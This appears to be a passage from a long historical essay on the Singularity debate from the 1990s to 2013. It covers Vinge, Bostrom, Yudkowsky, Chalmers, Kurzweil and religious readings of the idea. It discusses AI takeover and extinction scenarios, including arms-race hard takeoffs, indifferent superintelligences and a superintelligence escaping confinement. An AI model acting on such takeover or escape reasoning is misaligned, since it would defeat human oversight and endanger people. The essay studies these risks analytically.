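Even if there are moral truths, Yudkowsky's argument still requires the superintelligence to care about them, and plenty of people don't do what they know they ought to do. The upgraded victim's consent is also weak evidence, because changing somebody until they consent is different from getting their consent. By Vinge's account to Kevin Kelly, a mind that has grown so much may no longer be the person whose life is at stake.

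The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his own comment, called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt against its instructions and take up some worthy goal. He doubted that this was true even of humans, and he argued that a machine need not have a human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could spend its existence turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he found this implausible only because somebody would have to choose to build such a machine.

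Bostrom concluded that the values of the people who made superintelligences would determine what happened to everyone. Superintelligences would have enormous power to make the world fit their values, and, barring a serious mistake, those values would be the ones people had given them. His "track hypothesis" held that each plausible set of values has an end state that satisfies it best, and that once a superintelligence with those values gets started, the world moves towards that end state as if on rails. Predicting the far future would therefore mean studying the values of the people likely to be most influential when the first superintelligence arrives.

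The two men also gave opposite advice to engineers. Yudkowsky thought it "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI fixed goals, because the words defining them could change meaning as the machine developed. A robot told to serve humans might come to count robots as human. He preferred an AI that took its goals only from its own reasoning, and claimed it would stop if that reasoning went wrong. That safeguard might work for a machine that contradicts itself, but not for one that reasons consistently from a bad premise. It is also unclear how a machine with no goals could reason its way to one. Bostrom's advice amounts to choosing the goals well, since the machine will keep them.

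Bostrom's account still leaves plenty of room for extinction, even if the makers make no mistake and get exactly what they wanted. He mentioned the greatest total amount of pleasure as one possible value. A universe arranged for that purpose would probably not contain human beings, because they need a great deal of matter and are often unhappy.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Bostrom's track hypothesis assumes that people can foresee something about the world after the Singularity, which Vinge had often seemed to deny. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropian movement, quotes Vinge's explanation from a 1997 interview. Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same lessons would be "permanently clueless". He thought people could understand the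 results of past progress if someone explained them, as Twain could, but would be as unable as the goldfish to understand the world after the Singularity.

Hanson thought the fish was a bad example because it fails to understand people through being unable to think abstractly at all. Humans have general language, which lets them state and follow almost any idea if it is explained in enough detail. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued that a faster mind with more memory would differ from a human mind as a new computer differs from an old one. A mind that humans could not understand even in principle would have to differ from theirs as a computer differs from a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that anything was that far above humans.

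Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" led Vinge's admirers to scold anyone who tried to think past the Singularity. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the list, who had said that calling the Singularity unknowable ended inquiry the way Christians do when they appeal to the will of God. Scholars of religion later took up this comparison. Sandberg also thought it made people feel helpless. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke these admirers.

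Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to make it turn out well. Vinge had told his NASA audience that they could set the initial conditions and make events less hostile, but that advice is useless to people who cannot know what effect their actions will have.

People might be able to protect themselves from posthumans without understanding them well. During the open discussion, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. He thought humans might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that concerned them most. But the butterfly's instinct comes from millions of years of trouble with large animals, and humans would have no such history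 with posthumans. Even that instinct doesn't help the butterfly avoid insecticide.

Vinge conceded much of this point and reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few more years of progress, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past. He had no decisive argument against Hanson, and said he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim. But he liked to speculate about superhumans, and thought doing so would be a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff, where the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years or decades.

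He did not say why he attached this condition. Presumably a slow passage would leave time to use the results. In a hard takeoff, which lasts between hours and months, there would be no time to begin thinking, so any useful speculation would have to come first, and it would seem to matter at least as much as in a slow one.

The concession also weakens Vinge's 1993 claim that the Post-Human era would not fit the terms good and evil, because people who can partly understand that era in advance can partly judge it. He had used that claim to dismiss the question of whether his best case was really his worst.

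### Slow change, and separate niches

Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about the unknowable, and that their central disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become almost impossible to imagine after a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that something similar could happen within a few. Vinge's main argument was still the 1993 analogy with evolution, in which faster thinking brings faster progress. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had recently become vastly faster without much effect on economic growth.

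In his comment Hanson had also questioned whether gains in intelligence would speed up further gains. He argued that a mind improving itself will make the easy improvements first, so each further step may be harder. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter over the decades, but their design problems had also grown harder, and hardware had kept improving at about the same rate.

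Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he saw no reason for it to suddenly surpass that level. The world already contained billions of human-level minds, and they had not built a better one. A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and persuade slower people and companies to cooperate. If change came this way, there would be no single day on which humanity was destroyed or transformed. He pictured billions of people gradually adding to their own abilities alongside the machines.

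Slow change would give people time to notice and correct a mistake, but it doesn't determine the outcome. In Moravec's account, companies automate one department at a time, and humans still end up without a role.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would take no part in any transcendence. He expected power failures and faulty equipment to act like the resistance term that stops a quantity in a mathematical model from going to infinity. If a small group did transcend, he thought, the rest of the world would barely notice, and the group would still have to protect its supplies from envious outsiders. This reverses the usual worry that humans would need protection from transcended minds. Vinge disagreed, because he thought the group would soon have its own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. If he is right, the remaining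 humans would lose their only bargaining power, which is the group's dependence on them.

Sandberg asked how far ahead a small group could get, and his answer offers some reassurance to anyone worried about Vinge's sinister elite. To dominate everyone else, the group would need an unstoppable technology, a lead long enough to detect and prevent any rival project, and the will to use the technology despite desperate counterattacks. The United States had not achieved this with nuclear weapons. Advanced projects also need specialists from many fields, so Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He expected superintelligence to arrive among competing groups with many earlier prototypes, which would make it hard for any one of them to rule.

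The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that the new minds might want different things from people. He wrote that very intelligent beings need not wish to rule, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they live in different ways and mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might fill a niche that people have never used, and human life elsewhere could go on much as before. People might even harness some of the machines' activity, as they have harnessed the mould that makes penicillin.

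Vinge liked this comparison. He suggested that superhumans might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, or that people might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. But he warned that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck on Earth with everyone else.

Penicillin is an awkward example for Nielsen, because people use it to kill bacteria. Bacteria survive such drugs because they are widespread and extremely numerous, and can evolve resistance within a few years. Humans are large, breed slowly and tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures. A mind that cared as little about humans as people care about bacteria could wipe humans out with a change that bacteria would easily survive.

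None of this persuaded Vinge that the change would be slow. In a message to the list, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff among many small, networked processors. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle scenario from the writer Gregory Stock, in which people and machines grow together into one superorganism. Vinge did not want the outcome he ranked first. He had told More that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer". He again gave no odds on whether people would survive any of these scenarios.

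Hanson had tried to focus the debate on Vinge's definite theory, but he more or less gave up. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast those changes would happen.

### Improvement that looks like death

Three of the commentators came closer to Vinge's 1993 worry that his best outcome resembled his worst. One of them, Alexander Chislenko, who studied how minds and economies organise themselves, wrote that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when every change is an improvement. He called this "death forward".

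Chislenko thought the problem was subjective and had a simple solution, which was to "junk the outdated concept of static identity" and think of oneself as a process. A process can change completely and still continue, but it can also end, and his advice gives no way to tell which has happened. Someone who identifies with the long process of intelligence on Earth could be calm about merging with a greater mind, and just as calm about dying while machines carried on without him. Chislenko did care how the process went, though, and wanted a free-market society of many minds. He feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets.

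The novelist David Brin asked which type of Singularity would be worth having. He disliked the idea that everyone will combine into one godlike being, at least if that being absorbs all the individuals and then thinks one thought at a time. He traced the idea to the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In his novel *Earth* he had tried a version in which people remain separate while contributing to a new planetary layer of consciousness. He also asked whether, if machines were going to replace organic humans, people could design them to think of themselves as human.

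Brin's question makes succession a matter of upbringing. He compared humans to parents who want their children to do better than they did and find it poignant to imagine grandchildren living almost like gods. Those descendants might look back on people as "pretty good for souped-up cavemen". This is warmer than Moravec's libraries, but the humans a machine replaced would gain nothing from its belief that it was human.

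Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the Singularity, rejected the argument, which many people had put to him, that an endless life would have no sweetness without the threat of losing it. He thought this was how prisoners with no hope of escape console themselves, and he expected most people to find plenty to do with the time. Vinge said he agreed with Broderick's defence but added, "Radical optimism has apocalyptic endpoints". He wrote that this was true even without a hidden catch of the "monkey's paw" kind, a reference to the W. W. Jacobs story in which wishes come true in horrible ways. He was again thinking of immortality, which may end the person who wished for it even if everything goes to plan.

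Peter McCluskey suggested renaming the Singularity "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because he thought the mathematical word encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Vinge agreed that "singularity" wrongly implied that something would become infinite. He liked "the transcendence", and his only reservation was that it sounded religious. But the new name would have implied the happy outcome and left out extinction, and elsewhere in the same set of replies Vinge was not willing to assume the happy outcome.

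### A grim little story

Brin listed three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration. He thought a singularity very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This explains why he hoped for a singularity, but it is not evidence that one will come. He also treated the Singularity as the way to avoid destruction, whereas Vinge wrote that the Singularity, as he understood it, "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

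He also thought self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario" even without superhuman minds. He suspected that the 1990s were a short pause before weapons of mass destruction spread widely, rather than the beginning of a more peaceful age, as many people believed. He now said that if intelligence tends to kill its owners, this would explain the silence of other civilisations better than the Singularity would. Three years earlier, in his interview with Kelly, he had leaned towards the Singularity as the explanation.

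Bostrom's comment gives a reason for the darker view. He expected a superintelligence to spread from its home in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, whether or not its makers survived. If he is right, it would be easy to notice both transcended civilisations and machines that had killed their makers. Seeing neither would suggest that civilisations die before they reach either outcome, or that very few ever begin.

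Vinge's most specific account of extinction appears in his reply to Sandberg, who thought that a global disaster would probably only delay technology. Vinge agreed about ordinary disasters, including most wars, but wrote that a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two nations with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed wins for ever. They spy on one another with better and better technology, so each knows how close the other is. The race "telescopes" down to its final hours, when both sides take very big chances, and Vinge concluded that this "might be a real extinction event."

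In 1993 Vinge had given extinction one sentence, with no cause or motive. Here he supplies both, and neither requires a machine that hates people. Human officials make the decisions, believing that an hour's delay means permanent defeat, and they would be obviously tempted to launch a nuclear strike on the other side's laboratory. Sandberg had found it reassuring that rivals would probably stay close together, since nobody could then dominate. In Vinge's story that closeness leads to everyone's death, because neither side has a lead comfortable enough to let it be careful. The story also depends on the last stage being fast. If it took ten years, the losing side might catch up, perhaps by spying, or negotiate.

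Vinge criticized Yudkowsky most gently. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and almost certain to happen. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and took this as a reason to be careful. "Yes, yes! I want to say," he wrote, but he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired the same two claims, whether or not they were true. Supporters of such an ideology can feel both virtuous and sure of victory, and they have little reason to listen to anyone who would be hurt along the way.

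Vinge added that the pair of claims is sometimes true. He had made one of them himself, arguing in 1993 that the Singularity would happen if it could, and in the interview that More quotes he repeated that laws and public disapproval would not stop it. But he told the same interviewer that it was only one of the more plausible scenarios, and he would not say that it would be good for the people it happened to.

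## 1998 to 2010: from one unknowable event to a choice between outcomes

Within about four years of Vinge's gentle warning, Yudkowsky had stopped believing that the Singularity was bound to be good. He had come to the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalls borrowing *True Names* from the library and reading, on page 47, that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his own life's work.

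Within months he had written an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, the email announcing it, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth". He promised that the essay would show how incomprehensible smarter minds are and explain why discussing life after the Singularity is futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The combination is odd, since people don't usually hurry towards something they know nothing about unless they already trust it.

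The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the essay's main calculation. Suppose that machines do the research, and that computing speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, along with its forecast of a Singularity by 2021. In this picture everything happens at once, and people can decide only how soon.

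Yudkowsky did not keep to his own ban on discussing what came after the Singularity. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he offered "educated guesses" about life after Vinge's Singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he wrote of navigating "the possible futures" and proposed an institution to help reach the Singularity. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. He was now considering several futures, but he still assumed that the ones containing a Singularity were the good ones.

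### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky reexamined his mistake in a series of blog posts in September 2008. GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He had argued that building a superintelligence would lose nothing. If moral value exists, the superintelligence will probably discover what it is, and if it doesn't, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one.

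The first branch depends on the premise he gave up, that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find the right morality and then follow it. The second branch is no stronger, because someone can doubt that values exist outside human minds and still object strongly to the death of everyone they know.

Yudkowsky gave up the premise in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separated the task of creating a greater mind from the question of whether that mind would be benevolent, and treated benevolence as dependent on design decisions. But he did not yet feel that the design could fail. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares him at that time to a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't wear a seat belt. Earlier, he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but had believed that the Singularity itself was "invulnerable" because, if people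 lived to reach it, it would be too smart to go wrong. He then saw extinction as something that might happen instead of the Singularity, much as Vinge had in 1983.

In late 2002 he reconsidered the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. A short summary of his post *My Naturalistic Awakening* says that he recognised his mistakes when he imagined an optimisation process, by which he meant anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is an example, and it has produced both eyes and malaria. If an AI is a very powerful process of this kind, its power has no bearing on whether the outcomes it steers towards are good.

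This is why extinction becomes the default. Humans need oxygen, a narrow range of temperatures and a lot of farmland, and most goals a machine might have do not include providing them. A powerful enough machine will sooner or later use the land for something else. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he would not expect humans to survive it in the long run. Designers could cause extinction without making a machine hostile, simply by leaving people out of its goals, so ensuring human survival becomes an engineering task that somebody must complete before the machine starts work.

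Yudkowsky also thought that very few of the goals a machine could have would lead to a good future. If a good future requires a machine to value twenty separate things, and a careless designer has an independent, even chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all twenty is about one in a million. But designers don't choose goals at random, and the odds could be much better if the twenty values tend to occur together. Chalmers expects roughly this of machines made by copying or enhancing human brains, which would probably start with the basic values of the people they came from, including their faults.

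The abandoned premise also has a precedent in Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality rises with intelligence, Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a being can want anything, however rational it is, but he is not certain. Yudkowsky's change of mind therefore removes a reason for confidence that an undirected superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone, but it doesn't prove that one would. Losing that reason was enough for Yudkowsky to decide that he should not go ahead "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

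Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making an AI friendly would take longer than making a powerful one, so a project that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought the project would miss important things if it worked without a concrete design. Another reader replied that there is no point in being first with a machine you don't know to be safe. Both can be right. If they are, Vinge's argument about competition still holds, because a cautious project would not prevent the disaster if another project built the dangerous machine first.

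Yudkowsky's answer in the post is partly psychological. He suspected that researchers can vividly imagine a rival's headline but not their own fatal mistake. He had also realised that he was not "being graded on a curve", because even the best project in the world can be too bad to survive. The institute changed with him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and treat "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's idea.

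### Bostrom's four ways to fail

While Yudkowsky was changing his mind, Nick Bostrom grouped the bad outcomes under one name, existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, and its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

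He divides such disasters into four kinds, with names partly taken from T. S. Eliot:

- **Bangs:** Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** Human life continues, but people never manage to become posthuman.
- **Shrieks:** A posthuman world comes about, but it is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

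A transcendence can fail in any of these ways. In Bostrom's example of a bang, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His definition does not quite cover this case, because the calculator is intelligent and comes from Earth. He lists flawed superintelligence again under shrieks, where it fits better. Because the definition concerns intelligent life, humanity's physical extinction counts only if what replaces humanity is worth too little. Later writers would argue about that condition.

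In one of the shrieks, a single person takes the place of Vinge's sinister elite. The first person to move their mind into a computer speeds it up, improves it, and uses the improvements to find more. If this happens suddenly, everyone else is still at a human level when the new mind becomes powerful enough to stop them from following. That person has transcended in the way Vinge hoped people would, but Bostrom counts the result as a disaster for the rest of humanity.

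Vinge thought people would probably see a future without a Singularity as a golden age. Bostrom classes the same future as a crunch, an existential disaster that he calls "technological arrest", however pleasant it may be to live in. A world government that permanently banned the technology for a Singularity would be another crunch. Because Bostrom measures outcomes by lost potential, staying human is not a safe choice, which is a moral counterpart to Vinge's claim that the Singularity is unavoidable.

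Bostrom's whimper is the most direct challenge to Vinge's 1996 essay, in which Vinge hoped that losers would go on taking part. Machine minds and uploads (minds moved into computers) can copy themselves almost instantly, so they can evolve far faster than people. Some, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, will spend part of their resources on play, art or other things that bring no advantage. If property rights are perfect, the hobbyists survive with a shrinking share of the world. Otherwise, more efficient competitors take what they have, and the activities that win may not involve any consciousness. Bostrom thought the hobbyists might be safe only under a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. It would have to tax non-hobbyists for the hobbyists' benefit.

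Bostrom also gave a probability of disaster, which Vinge had never done. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. The figure covers every kind of existential disaster, not just those involving AI, and he does not derive it from a calculation. He recommends a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

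He doubted, as Vinge would have, that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a profitable technology. But he thought people could affect the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. This advice is more specific than Vinge's about setting initial conditions, although it still requires knowing which technologies are protective. He favoured developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. He also favoured intelligence amplification, despite the scenario in which an upload shuts everyone else out.

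### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's promise

Far more people learned of the two outcomes from a magazine article and a popular book. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident might do unlimited harm. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. He traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he drew heavily on Moravec's picture of robots that outcompete humans.

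Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) credits Vinge in its short history of the idea but describes a different Singularity. Vinge's depends on the arrival of a superhuman mind, and a merger of people and machines is only one route to it. Kurzweil's results from a general acceleration of technology, which he expected to culminate around 2045, and the merger is central to it. He thought the resulting civilisation would still be human, although most of its intelligence would not be biological.

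Chalmers cites Kurzweil for ways in which a singularity might be good and Joy for ways in which it might be bad. The citations fairly reflect their conclusions, but both men also acknowledged the opposing case. Joy accepted that the technologies could make lives longer and better. Kurzweil wrote a long chapter on the dangers of these technologies and argued for building defences instead of giving up the research.

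Kurzweil and Joy differed most usefully on what becomes of a person. Kurzweil thought of a person as a pattern that can persist while its material changes, like the pattern of water in a stream. He admitted that copies make this puzzling, since a perfect copy of him could exist while he was still alive. Joy asked whether people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and thought that humanity might well be lost in the process. Though he was the pessimist, he shared Vinge's worry about the happy outcome. Joy took it as a reason to refuse the whole project, while Vinge still wanted to take part.

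Bostrom, who thanks Joy for discussions, could not have accepted giving up every route to posthumanity for good. Doing so would avoid the sudden extinctions he calls bangs, but it would be what he calls a crunch, in which human life continues but can never become posthuman.

### Chalmers's four options

By 2010 the word "singularity" had several meanings. Chalmers borrows Yudkowsky's 2007 classification, which links Kurzweil with accelerating change, Vinge with an "event horizon" that nobody can see past, and Good with the intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses Good's meaning in his own paper. This is sensible for a philosopher who wants premises to examine, but it leaves out the limit on prediction that led Vinge to choose the word.

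He is less certain than Vinge that the event will come. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will not want to take the next step. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because another country would then get there first. Vinge made the same argument in his 1993 essay.

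Chalmers asks how to maximise the chance of a desirable outcome. He would begin with AI based on human brains if possible, and otherwise give machines values friendly to humans. Like Vinge, he thinks that a superintelligence that wanted to escape confinement almost certainly would. He would still confine the earlier, weaker systems to a virtual world and prevent information about people from getting in. He then lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with such minds: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines have little or nothing to do with one another. Inferiority means that humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings, and integration means that humans become superintelligent too.

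| Vinge's case in 1993 | Nearest option | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical extinction | Extinction | Exact |
| Stay-behinds whom the successors treat kindly | Inferiority | Good, even if they seem to be in charge |
| Humans as their own successors | Integration | Good for as long as they remain separate people |
| Human-level minds as parts of larger ones | None | Partly resembles three of the options |

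Isolation has no clear counterpart in the essay. It is closer to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where most Powers ignore the species they have left behind.

The human-level components don't fit neatly into any of Chalmers's outcomes for humans. Perhaps every biological human is dead, which would be extinction. But the components are also far weaker than the minds they serve, as in inferiority, and they are literally integrated into a superintelligence, though not in the way Chalmers recommends. He asks "what is our place within that world?", which assumes it will be clear who "we" are. A component copied from a human brain and trimmed to suit a job may be one of us, a descendant, or only equipment with some familiar habits.

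Chalmers prefers integration. Extinction is obviously bad for the people concerned, isolation would cut them off from progress elsewhere, and inferiority may not be workable because the machines would run so much faster. He thinks people who want to keep up will probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run, so he asks whether they would survive the change.

### Dave and the thimble

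Chalmers's test case is a man called Dave. If a machine scans Dave's brain and runs a copy while Dave is still alive, the copy seems to be somebody else, and destroying the original does not seem to turn the copy into Dave. But if surgeons replace one per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job, no single operation seems enough to kill him, and after a hundred months his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers finds both arguments strong, although their conclusions conflict if a sudden transfer is no worse than a gradual one. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, and would choose it for himself. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person dies.

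Vinge's difficulty arises after Dave's operations. The surgeons take care that Dave works exactly as he did before, so his friends will find him unchanged and he will agree with them. But integration requires him to work very differently. Chalmers discusses this in a few sentences. He thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives enhancement if it proceeds one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

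That is a defensible answer to whether Dave still exists, but Vinge was asking about fellow-feeling. Thirty doublings would make Dave's mind about a billion times larger. Each mind could be continuous with the one before it, and the last could still care no more about Dave's hopes than Dave cares about what he wanted for his third birthday. Chalmers allows that there may be no deep fact about survival, only futures that a person has more or less reason to care about. If so, the chain of small steps does not answer Vinge's question.

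In all these examples, too, engineers copy or repair one man, Dave. Chalmers imagines him becoming the machines' peer. Dave never merges with anybody else, whereas Vinge had expected selves to merge as well as grow.

Separating the outcomes let people identify causes of extinction, roughly estimate its probability and start working to prevent it. But the good outcome was now presented as the alternative to extinction, which made its own dangers easier to define away. Bostrom says that a successful upload preserves a mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, and he describes posthumans as beings "we might one day be able to become". Anyone who accepts those definitions has already assumed that the person survives the change.

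Chalmers warns against an AI that fulfils people's values by changing them. Yet people who grow into superintelligences will also change their values, agreeing to each step, and their values may end up just as far from the ones they started with. Their consent makes a moral difference, but it does not guarantee that they would have wanted the final step when they took the first.

Bostrom comes closest to Vinge's worry when he asks whether a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it must, he writes, even a smooth transition eighty years away could be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He calls this a profound problem about value and leaves it unsolved. His concern here is for the people who die before they can become posthuman, some 150,000 a day, while Vinge also worried about those who would live long enough to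 do so.

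## 1998 to 2013: religious and literary readings

Bostrom and Chalmers had separated destruction from transcendence so that people could avoid the first and work towards the second. Many readers with a background in religion or literature recombined them because they had seen the two together before. In the Book of Revelation, the same event destroys the old world and begins a new one, and each person's fate depends on which side they are on. Sandberg and Brin had made brief religious comparisons in 1998, and other writers developed the comparison over the next fifteen years, some seriously and some as a joke.

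### Geraci's apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books about robots borrow from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and set up a purified kingdom. Human beings are too sinful to live there as they are, so they receive glorified, angelic bodies. In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner quoted Geraci's four-part summary of the pattern: a world divided in two, a sense of alienation, a new world that removes the division, and purified bodies for the people who will live there.

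Geraci found all four in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, where the division is between mind and body. In their account, people learn slowly, forget quickly and die soon, but technological evolution will rescue them by producing a world of computation where uploaded minds live for ever. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci adds that both men expect a resurrection. They predict that future minds will have enough computing power to simulate people who have died, and they consider the replica as good as the original. Resurrection is the most convincing parallel, because it does not follow from faster computers.

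Geraci also claims that widespread Judaeo-Christian beliefs caused these ideas, but most of his evidence concerns how far the ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. *IEEE Spectrum*, which had a circulation of more than 385,000 professionals, ran a special report on the Singularity in 2008. Most of the contributors thought the event distant or impossible, while Vinge and Hanson wrote in its favour. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Kurzweil's Singularity University. These figures are evidence of the books' influence, but they don't establish where the ideas came from. The survey respondents who had read a book also did not necessarily believe it. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed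 the claims.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories first installed robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. If a machine can already belong to the sacred world, nobody has to leave the body or end the present age to reach it. But one country is a small sample, and Geraci himself asks for much more data. The underlying wish also appears outside Judaism and Christianity. The sociologist James Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, cites a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years.

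### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will suddenly lift believers off the earth and leave everyone else to years of disaster. The preacher John Darby began spreading a version of the doctrine in the 1830s, and Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) brought it to a huge audience.

The joke that the Singularity is a Rapture for computer enthusiasts goes back at least to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls it "the Rapture for nerds" (quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction). A review in the Los Angeles Review of Books credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and describes it as dismissive and ironic. At nearly the same time, the Extropians were making a similar joke about themselves, calling the coming changes "the technorapture", according to Williams (1999) in *On our way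 to the technorapture*. The better-known wording, "the rapture of the nerds", appears in remarks by the novelist Charles Stross that Canavan (2008) reproduces on his blog. Stross attributed it to MacLeod, slightly misquoting him.

Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, explains that the Cassini Division in MacLeod's novel is a military force that guards humanity against godlike post-humans. It cannot understand their goals and plans to attack them first. Since superhuman minds exist in this story and may be lethal, the character's joke must be aimed at people who expected them to bring salvation, not at the idea that they will ever arrive. Stross was instead criticizing novelists who had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

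Stross and Cory Doctorow used the phrase as the title of their 2012 comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. About a billion people remain on Earth, and everyone else has joined a vast computing cloud built from dismantled moons and planets. Those who remain include Christian believers in the United States, which has become the Sovereign Christian States of America. The hero, a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have moved to the cloud, has to testify before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate the humans who still have bodies. The novel thus includes both of Vinge's outcomes, since most people have already transcended and the rest face possible extinction.

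Hughes thought the joke described a real attitude. In his view, most believers in the Singularity expected that they and other well-connected technologists would be among the lucky people who merged with a superintelligence, though he gives no figures. They disagreed about how it would treat everyone else. Hughes quotes a passage from Moravec's *Robot* (1999) in which an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Moravec adds that this may be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth. Williams describes the terms for leaving. Anyone who wants to exceed biological limits must give up their legal status as a human, and receives a severance payment large enough to get off the planet.

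Hughes interprets this as salvation for an elect and damnation for late adopters. The comparison fits the consequences, but Moravec's late adopters have done nothing wrong and are only slow, poor, or fond of where they live.

### Filling in the empty Earth

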